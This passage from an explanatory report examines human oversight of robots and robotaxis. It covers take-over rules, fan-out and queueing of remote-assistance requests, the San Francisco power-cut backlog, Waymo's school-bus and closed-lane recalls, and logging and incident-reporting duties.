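The Tempe evidence for attention monitoring is therefore an argument about what might have happened, not a measured reduction in crashes. Monitoring also intrudes on operators' privacy and adds alerts of its own. It measures where people look, which is only partly related to what they are thinking about. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) note in *Attune* that eye tracking alone can't determine why a person's gaze moved, so their system asks operators to watch two robots, then replay the video and explain their own gaze shifts.

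Drills may help operators respond faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about one second sooner the second time they had to do so in an experiment. However, the second take-over usually came soon after the first, so the experiments don't show whether the improvement lasts for weeks. Companies could run drills by inserting artificial faults into an operator's work, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Operators would then see faults more often, which might also make them less complacent.

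Frequent drills could also teach operators to assume that an emergency is a drill. If an operator has one drill a week and one real emergency a year, 98% of the emergencies they see will be drills. They must therefore respond to every one as if it were real, and the drill should end only after they have. The safest place to insert faults is a simulator or a recording. If a company uses a working robot, someone other than the operator has to watch the real situation during the drill.

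### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 combines several of these remedies. It is an international standard for cars that can keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and if the driver doesn't respond, it must strengthen the warning within four seconds.

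If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin immediately. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available to respond. When a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

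When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the transition demand early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop, so it must issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the event. Few sensors can reliably detect a problem that far ahead, but a map can show where the motorway ends.

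Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to make a first response. It is more than three times the average take-over time and somewhat longer than the rough estimate of 7.4 seconds for the slowest one in 100. But drivers in the study by Merat and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. The regulation can require the car to wait for a driver to take the wheel, but a driver who has done so may not have understood the traffic.

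The manoeuvre is safer than driving on without a working system or an available driver, but it can leave the car stopped in a motorway lane. The overall risk therefore depends on how often drivers fail to respond.

The ten-second figure also depends on the driver already being in the seat and having no other car to attend to. A remote assistant may be dealing with another robot when the request arrives, and any time the request waits in a queue leaves less time to act.

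## One operator overseeing many robots

A company saves little labour if every robot needs its own operator, so it will usually want one person to look after several. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can supervise effectively. It depends on how often the robots need help, how long each problem takes to fix, and what happens when several robots need help at once.

### Calculating fan-out

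In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed a formula with two inputs. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for ten minutes on average and then needs one minute of help. It takes up one minute of the operator's time in every 11, so the operator has time for 11 robots:

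fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 10/1 + 1 = 11

The added 1 is the robot that the operator is helping while the other ten work.

This answer is optimistic because it leaves the operator no spare time. It requires each robot to need help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one, but robots get stuck at irregular times. If both times varied randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that 11 robots would keep the operator busy 84% of the time. Each robot would wait a little over two minutes, on average, for its one minute of help.

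Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula. A robot may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the two kinds of waiting add up to one minute on average, the same warehouse robot gives

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6

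Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Its accuracy also depends on the figure used for waiting time, which itself depends on the number of robots. Under the random pattern above, the queue alone would cause an average wait of about 38 seconds with six robots and 129 seconds with 11. Putting 129 seconds into the formula would give a fan-out of about four. A company therefore has to measure waiting times with roughly the number of robots it plans to use.

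Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich note that the operator has to find the robot that most needs help and then work out what is going on around it. They suspected that this second step, which they call context acquisition, limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. For example, an operator who switches to a robot's front camera has to remember or look up what is behind the robot.

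A high fan-out doesn't always mean the system is good. Olsen and Goodrich note that engineers can increase neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Neglect time is also hard to measure when a robot only seems to be doing well. Their example is a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. The warehouse robot with the wrong box would likewise seem to need no help.

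### Experiments with several robots

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground vehicles. They also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With the warehouse robot's averages and random requests, an operator overseeing eight robots would be busy just under 70% of the time.

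In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones followed a planned mission, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. A drone that queued while the operator helped another waited 35 seconds on average. When a drone needed help and the operator did nothing, the wait averaged 264 seconds. These periods of inactivity made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

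Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help at the time. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence. The figure for unnoticed problems may also be too high, because an operator who had seen a problem but was still thinking before touching the controls would have counted as unaware.

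How operators give instructions also affects how many robots they can handle. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through road works. One to four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They placed points on a map, drew a path with the mouse, or chose from paths the software suggested.

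On a 20-point scale, average task load rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Choosing a suggested path worked best, with an average task load of 6.1, compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. The gap in missed requests between drawing and the other methods widened sharply with four cars.

With four cars instead of one, the average deviation from the centre of the lane over the route rose by about 25%. The total deviation, added up over time, was about four times as high, but four cars would produce that total even if each drove as well as before. The experiment assumed that the software could still suggest usable paths. If the software misinterprets the road works, it may suggest several bad paths, and an operator with three other cars waiting has little time to reject them all.

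A display can change how people divide their attention without making the work feel easier. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface, which adds virtual displays to the real scene, with ordinary remote control of a robot team. Average workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 out of 5 respectively. But people using the mixed-reality interface tended to send robots to search different areas, while those using ordinary remote control often dealt with one robot at a time.

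The number of robots can also change suddenly, for instance when a colleague goes on a break. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. They were less accurate if the number of drones had just jumped by eight or more than if it had stayed the same. Changes of two made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease people tended to rate their workload as equal to or higher than usual for that number, as if some of the earlier effort persisted.

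Hunt and colleagues call the effects of small changes modest and acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Their experiment tested how well people watch a group, not how well they solve its problems. Still, it gives some reason to hand over robots a few at a time.

The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At the final exercise in November 2021, their team used up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus simulated ones, in a mock town. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose tactics, such as surveying a building. Software then selected suitable robots, which planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could arrange for others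 to replace them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system from the same exercise, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 were in the overload range, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). The share was about one in six during the first 35 minutes of one shift, when official visitors were watching and the plan was to launch all 91 physical robots immediately.

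These results don't show that any operator could supervise 100 robots alone. The only two commanders had helped develop the system, and other team members watched for safety and changed batteries. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a typical value from a model, even though one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The workload estimates also don't show whether a commander would have noticed one drone behaving oddly among a hundred.

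The experiments produced very different numbers because the operators had different jobs. Four cars that each need a path drawn by hand can overload someone who could direct dozens of drones as a group. A fan-out measured when everything goes to plan may therefore be far too high once individual robots need attention.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

An operator can have plenty of free time on average and still be unavailable when a robot needs help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from measurements on a single robot that one person rescuing ten robots as they learned a task would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits. If ten robots asked for help at random times, about one request in four on the most demanding task would arrive while the operator was already busy.

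Large companies share requests among a group of operators. Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance agents, including its emergency response team, were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests instead of each supervising 43 particular cars, so this ratio isn't a fan-out in the usual sense.

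We can't tell whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how often the cars ask for help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked the seven companies how often this happens in its letters, and all of them refused to answer. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance.

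The following request rates are therefore assumptions. Each request takes an agent one minute, so 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute.

| Assumed situation | Requests per minute | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 cars ask once an hour | 50 | 71% |
| 900 cars ask every five minutes and the rest don't ask | 180 | 257% |
| 900 cars ask every five minutes and 2,100 ask once an hour | 215 | 307% |

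In the first situation, if requests came at random and independently of each other, only about one in 200 would have to wait, because at least one of the 70 agents would nearly always be free. With a single operator who was busy 71% of the time, the average request would wait two and a half minutes. Sharing requests therefore lets a company provide the same service with fewer people.

Sharing helps much less when the same event makes many cars send requests at once. In the second situation, requests at first exceed what the agents can answer by 110 each minute. A car that is already waiting does not send another request, so requests arrive more slowly as more cars stop, and the backlog cannot exceed 900, the number of cars in the fleet.

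Suppose each car drives for four minutes between getting one answer and needing the next. At 70 answers a minute for 900 cars, each car gets one about every 13 minutes. It spends four of those minutes driving, one with an agent and nearly eight waiting. The backlog therefore settles at about 550 stopped cars, with about 280 driving and 70 getting help.

The delay could also affect cities where nothing is wrong. If the other 2,100 cars share the same queue and agents answer in order of arrival, the average wait for all cars rises to about 16 minutes. A car facing an unusual obstacle in Phoenix would wait behind hundreds of cars in another city that all need help with one shared problem.

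### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may first send a request to an agent to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some answers came late enough to worsen the congestion.

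Fortune reported that some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve round them. One resident saw five at the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for police and firefighters.

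The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal. It is unclear how badly the request system failed, because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of agents on duty or the length of the delays. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's explanation is largely the same, but it emphasises the exceptional scale of the power cut, while Koopman argues that a company should be ready for such events.

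A shortage of agents may not have been the only cause. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage alone. He also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might then have to free the front car before answering the one behind would help, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

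At a public hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, described at least four junctions where police had to help get Waymo cars out of the way, according to Futurism's summary of a report by the news site SFGate. Police called the company or a tow truck, or moved the cars themselves. One member of her staff who phoned Waymo was on hold for nearly an hour and could not tell the company during that time which cars were causing the most trouble.

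Carroll said that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representative pointed to the company's training for 1,000 of the city's emergency workers, but one city supervisor objected that the work still fell to them. Waymo told SFGate that emergency workers had asked for a way to move its cars, and that it did not want having them do so to become the normal solution.

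A long wait does much less harm if the car waits in a safe place. A car that parks at the kerb before it requests help can wait ten minutes without blocking an ambulance, unlike one that stops in the middle of a junction. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that many of the incidents it examined required help from emergency workers. Smith has argued for several years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for where and how a car stops.

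### Handling many requests at once

A company can prepare for such events in several ways, and each has its own risk.

**Merging requests.** Software can group requests from many cars, as it groups alerts from one robot, so that an agent sees a single item such as "power cut, 500 cars waiting". This carries the same risk as grouping alerts, because the group can hide a car that has stopped for a different reason, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

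**One answer for many robots.** An agent could confirm once that the power is off in a district and send that answer to every car there. Suppose the district has 500 cars and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. If agents answered each car separately, about ten cars would get a wrong answer. With one shared answer, the average is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 500 cars get a wrong answer. However, a company could have three people check the shared answer, which would be impractical for 500 separate ones.

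A shared answer should also cover only what the cars have in common. An agent can tell all of them that the lights have no power, but not that every junction is clear. Each car still has to check for traffic and pedestrians itself, and it needs a way to reject the shared answer if its own signal is working.

Some requests for help matter more than others, such as one from a car blocking a fire station. Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to choose which robot gets help next. The software can present the robots in a fixed order, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent case until last. The operator can choose from a list, which may lead to better choices but takes longer as the list grows. Or the software can rank the robots by how much they seem to need help.

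Automatic ranking is the obvious choice for hundreds of cars, and some of Colley and colleagues' participants asked for it with only four. But a poor ranking can be worse than a fixed order. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot with a broken wheel keeps returning to the top of the list because it makes no progress, although the operator can't help it. They also warn that operators may need longer to understand a situation if they don't know why the software chose it. The software should therefore show why it chose a robot and stop moving robots that need a mechanic to the top.

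**Surge staffing.** The 900 cars in the example would need 180 agents to answer 180 requests a minute, and more to keep waits short. A company could train other employees to help in emergencies, but they would have to start quickly. If all 900 cars entered the power cut at about the same time, roughly 500 would be waiting after ten minutes. If the extra staff needed half an hour to log in, the streets would already be blocked. They would also be working under pressure with little recent practice.

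**Limits on fleet size.** If each car requests help once every five minutes, 70 agents can serve at most 350 cars. A company could keep the number of cars in any one area below such a limit, or withdraw cars when waiting times start to rise, as Koopman suggested. This reduces the demand for help without training anyone, but it means fewer rides on ordinary days. To set the limit, a company must guess how often cars will request help in the worst event, and it may have little experience to base that guess on. Withdrawing cars may leave passengers without a ride home during an emergency, and a car that can't cross a junction without help may not be able to reach a parking space.

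Another remedy is to let robots proceed without asking, which was Waymo's main change after the power cut. A car that doesn't need confirmation can't get stuck in the queue for it, so this may be the only remedy that still works when a disaster also cuts the connection to the agents. However, the car loses a check on its judgement. For example, a light can be dark in one direction while cross traffic still has a green light, and a car that infers a general power cut with high confidence might drive into the path of that traffic. Information from the electricity company would be a useful independent check, though it may be out of date or too coarse to cover every junction.

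The value of the human check depends on how often it improves what the car does. If agents prevented a mistake in one confirmation out of 1,000, and the cars had asked at all 7,000 dark signals, the agents would have prevented about seven mistakes that day. The company would have to weigh that benefit against the harm done by stationary cars and the wrong answers agents sometimes give, as one did about the school bus in Austin. Waymo can estimate these numbers from its own records by comparing what each car planned before it asked with what it did afterwards, but outsiders can't do so while the companies keep their request rates secret.

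## Catching repeated failures across a fleet

When an operator sees a robotaxi creep past a school bus, the cause could be a dirty lens, a confusing street or a fault in software that thousands of other cars are running. To find out which, engineers have to compare events across the fleet, which they can do only if the robots and the operators' screens keep good records.

### From one event to a finding

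Suppose the warehouse company now has 200 robots, half with new software and half with the old version, all doing similar work. One evening a robot halts at an empty doorway for six seconds, then carries on. The supervisor forgets about it, but the event stays in the robot's log, a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, computed and did. An engineer searches the month's logs for unexplained halts and finds 40, of which 36 were on robots with the new software. If the software made no difference, the engineer would expect about 20 of the halts to be on those robots, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

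The engineer grouped the events by symptom. Symptoms are easy to search for, but events with the same symptom can have different causes. Grouping by cause is more useful for repairs, but it requires explaining each event.

Engineers can test an explanation by replaying the recorded sensor data through the old and new versions of the software. If the old version drives through the doorway and the new one halts, the update is probably responsible. Replay becomes less reliable once the software acts differently from the robot in the recording, because the people in the recording can't react to what it does. A worker who walked behind the halted robot might appear to walk straight through the moving one. Engineers then need a simulator in which people respond to the robot, and the result depends on how realistic those responses are.

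Near misses, events that could have hurt somebody but didn't, are more common than injuries, so a company that tracks them can find a problem sooner. If one halt in 500 led to a forklift hitting the robot, the company would see hundreds of halts, on average, before the first collision. But near misses are good evidence only about injuries with the same causes. H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) estimated that there were 300 accidents without injury for every one that caused a major injury. Later safety researchers have challenged both the ratio and the assumption that minor and major accidents have the same causes.

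### Recording what the operator saw

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states, so investigators could work out how and why an accident happened.

The operator's console needs its own log, because a recorder inside the robot can't capture everything the operator sees on a screen that may be in another city. The recorder may hold the camera image that the robot sent but not the blurred or delayed version that reached the operator.

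| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The images on the screen, and when the camera took them | Could the operator have seen the stop arm? |
| The wording of the question and the possible answers | Could an unsure operator say so? |
| When the alert appeared, when the operator opened it and what they pressed | Was there time to look properly? |
| Other robots and alerts on the screen | Was the operator busy with something else? |
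| The robot's estimate and plan before and after the answer | Did the answer change what the robot did? |
| The software versions of the robot and the console | Would an operator see the same screen today? |

The two logs also need a common clock. If the console's clock runs half a second fast, the combined record may show an operator approving a movement that had already begun.

A letter to Waymo from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, shows what investigators may ask for. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked when each car had requested remote help and demanded all video of the remote assistants' involvement. It also wanted video of each event next to synchronised displays of the car's planned path, speed and predictions for other road users. For traffic violations without a crash, the video had to start at least 30 seconds before the violation, so a recorder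 that switched on only when the car detected a problem would have started too late.

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lets companies rate a robot's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses in court. A robot that explains its behaviour clearly but keeps no record of it can score well for users and badly for investigators. The standard doesn't set a minimum score for a particular robot, so a regulator or customer still has to set one.

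### Testing new software on a working fleet

In shadow mode, new software runs on a robot without controlling it. The old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and logs what it would have done. Engineers can then examine the cases where the two versions' actions differ. However, a shadow-mode trial covers only the situations the robots encounter, so a trial in July would include few school buses.

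In a staged release, a company gives the new software control of a few robots first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The chance of catching a problem this way depends on how often the robots meet the situation that causes it. Suppose a new version wrongly drives past one stopped school bus in 500. If the first ten cars meet 100 buses between them, the chance that they make the mistake even once is only 18%. The company would need about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it.

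A company can also decide in advance how many events of one kind will make it halt operation. Without such a limit, managers have to decide under financial pressure to keep operating, when each event seems to have its own explanation. The company must be able to count events without relying on the faulty software, since a car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't report that it passed one.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

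In late 2025, Waymo traced a fault in its robotaxis to a single software release. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking it and move the car out of the way while the bus's stop arm was still out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

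Waymo's own monitoring found the first event that the company later linked to the fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. In Atlanta the same day, a car stopped for a bus and then drove round the front of it, near students getting off. The descriptions differ, so these may be separate events. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the Atlanta event from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

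In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to approve the fix and another 18 to finish installing it. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days. A slower installation gives engineers a chance to notice new faults, but it also leaves the old one in some cars for longer. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, three days before the installation was complete.

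Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the school district had evidence that did not depend on the vehicles' own software. The district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's office that investigates vehicle defects, cited the district's count in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked the company whether it would file a recall.

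Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. All 3,067 cars it covered already had the new software, so the recall didn't change how they drove, but it put the fault and its history on public record. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company refused to suspend service near schools because it believed the update was sufficient.

The district disagreed. In a letter that GovTech quotes, it called the updates "clearly not working as intended" and described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. It had counted five incidents in November, but some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December, which is better evidence that the fix was not working because the installation was complete by then. The NTSB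 records two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

The later incidents don't necessarily have the same cause. On 12 January, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent the car past the bus. A fix that stopped cars from trying to avoid blocking the bus could have worked perfectly without preventing this. An engineer who groups events by cause might therefore count two failures, one of them corrected. Grouping them by symptom would show that the failure is continuing, which is what matters for the safety of a child crossing the road.

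On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the installation, the regulator opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was supposedly in every car. Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

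Citations are a weak measure of progress. The first known event didn't lead to one, and a drop over the summer may only mean that schools were closed. A better measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drives on too early. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for every car, but neither the agency nor the company has published a rate.

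Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps to show whether robotaxis make the street safer overall, but to judge whether the fix worked, engineers need to compare how often the cars passed school buses before and after it.

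### Closed freeway lanes

Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, although the company had recalled its cars for a similar problem in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 earlier entries. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

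The June update helped cars recognise construction zones, gave these zones priority over other hazards, and slowed cars when they detected they might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway service resumed from 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

The new entries began about three months later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Accounts differ on when three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the incident to 5 November, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the following week, which would fit the entries of 9 November.

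California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. It also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars. As of 30 November it had no final fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

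A preset limit might have stopped the series earlier. Suppose a company accepts an average of one entry a month and halts freeway driving after four within any 30 days. If entries were independent, a fleet averaging one a month would have four or more in only about 2% of months. Eight entries occurred in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, so at least four fell within either the first 30 days or the last 30. The limit would have halted freeway driving by 6 November, before the three entries of 9 November, provided the company learned of each entry promptly. Where construction workers could be killed, the right limit may be a single entry.

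In both recalls, the software also let a lesser concern override a barrier, a pattern that a search for either symptom would miss. In the school-bus case, it put keeping out of the bus's way above staying stopped. In at least some of the May entries, it put avoiding other hazards above staying out of a closed lane. Engineers who recognized this pattern could have searched the logs for other cases, such as cars that leave a police stop to avoid blocking traffic. The causes of the autumn entries aren't public, so we don't know whether such a search would have prevented them.

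### Caught before harm?

In one sense the system worked, because the company and the state took the cars off the freeway before the closed-lane entries caused any reported injuries or collisions. The passengers may still have felt harmed. One told CBS News that he had expected to die when his car sped through a construction zone in May with police behind it.

Zero injuries in 11 entries is also weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no injuries. Including the 13 earlier entries lowers that 24% to 12%, which is still too optimistic because several cars sometimes entered the same closure together, so their entries were not independent.

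Finding a failure before it injures anyone helps little if the failure recurs. Waymo reacted within a day to the entries of 19 April and 18 May, but each time the problem came back in some form. The table compares the cases, with the time to correction measured from the first known event.

| Failure | First known event | How it came to light | Limits in the meantime | Update in every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
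| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Company monitoring, bus cameras, news media | None near schools | 56 days, but incidents continued |
| Closed lanes, spring | 11 April 2026 | Company review; first observer not stated | Freeway driving restricted twice | 79 days, but entries resumed in October |
| Closed lanes, autumn | 1 October 2026 at the earliest | Not stated for most entries | California ban, then a national halt | None by 30 November |
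| Ignoring an officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | A crash | None reported | 182 days |

A second recall from 19 November covers the last case. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped when a police officer signalled to it, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then drove forward into another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished installing the update on 6 November. This failure was the only one of the four discovered through a collision, and it took the longest to correct of the three that have an update. There are too few cases to show a pattern, and some software problems are harder than others.

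### What companies have to report

In the United States, the main source of federal data is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Under the amendment that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report less serious crashes monthly if they caused more than $1,000 of damage.

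The order therefore helps most after a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that the company's report prompted an investigation that month. The order doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything, which helps explain why the school-bus investigation started with a news report.

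Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to send a "notice of noncompliance" to a driverless car's company when the car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. These notices can reveal violations before a crash, but only those an officer sees.

The EU AI Act has separate duties for logging and reporting. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed requirements.

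Article 73 requires providers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. An incident is serious if it causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A robot arm that swings past a worker's head without touching it probably wouldn't qualify. Like Article 14, these articles don't apply directly to driverless cars.

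### Arguments about disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. Exact times and places could identify passengers, and a description of how the software failed may help competitors. But withholding details can stop outsiders from checking a report. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13269* reproduces a crash report from Austin in which the day and the street names are blank. Without them, a school district would struggle to match the report to its own video. One compromise is to give the regulator the full record and publish an edited version, as long as an independent party decides what to remove.

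Reporting also takes time that engineers could spend on repairs, and NHTSA said its 2025 changes would remove unnecessary burdens. A duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm the regulator with harmless detours, much as a flood of alarms overwhelms an operator. But reports can be short. Waymo described all 13 entries in its June recall in two short paragraphs. A rule limited to violations that could kill somebody, such as entering a construction zone, would add little work unless such events are common, in which case the regulator needs to know about them.

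Published crash counts can mislead. Platform Aeronaut warns that a car's involvement in a crash doesn't mean it was at fault. A company whose cars have sensitive bump detectors may report scrapes that another company never notices. Few human drivers report minor collisions, so a simple comparison can make robots look worse than people.

Other comparisons can make robots look better than they are. Potter notes that Waymo has defended itself by claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't reflect the closed-lane entries, because none ended in a crash. A good crash record is evidence about the fleet's overall safety so far, but much weaker evidence about a new fault that hasn't had time to injure anyone.

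Organisations can differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, groups news stories about the June recall under one incident, although the recall describes 13 entries. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked the company to count a complaint and a field report about the same event separately. These two methods could produce totals for the same events that differ by a factor of ten or more.

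### Whether reporting prevents harm

The best-known argument for sharing reports of near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

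The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

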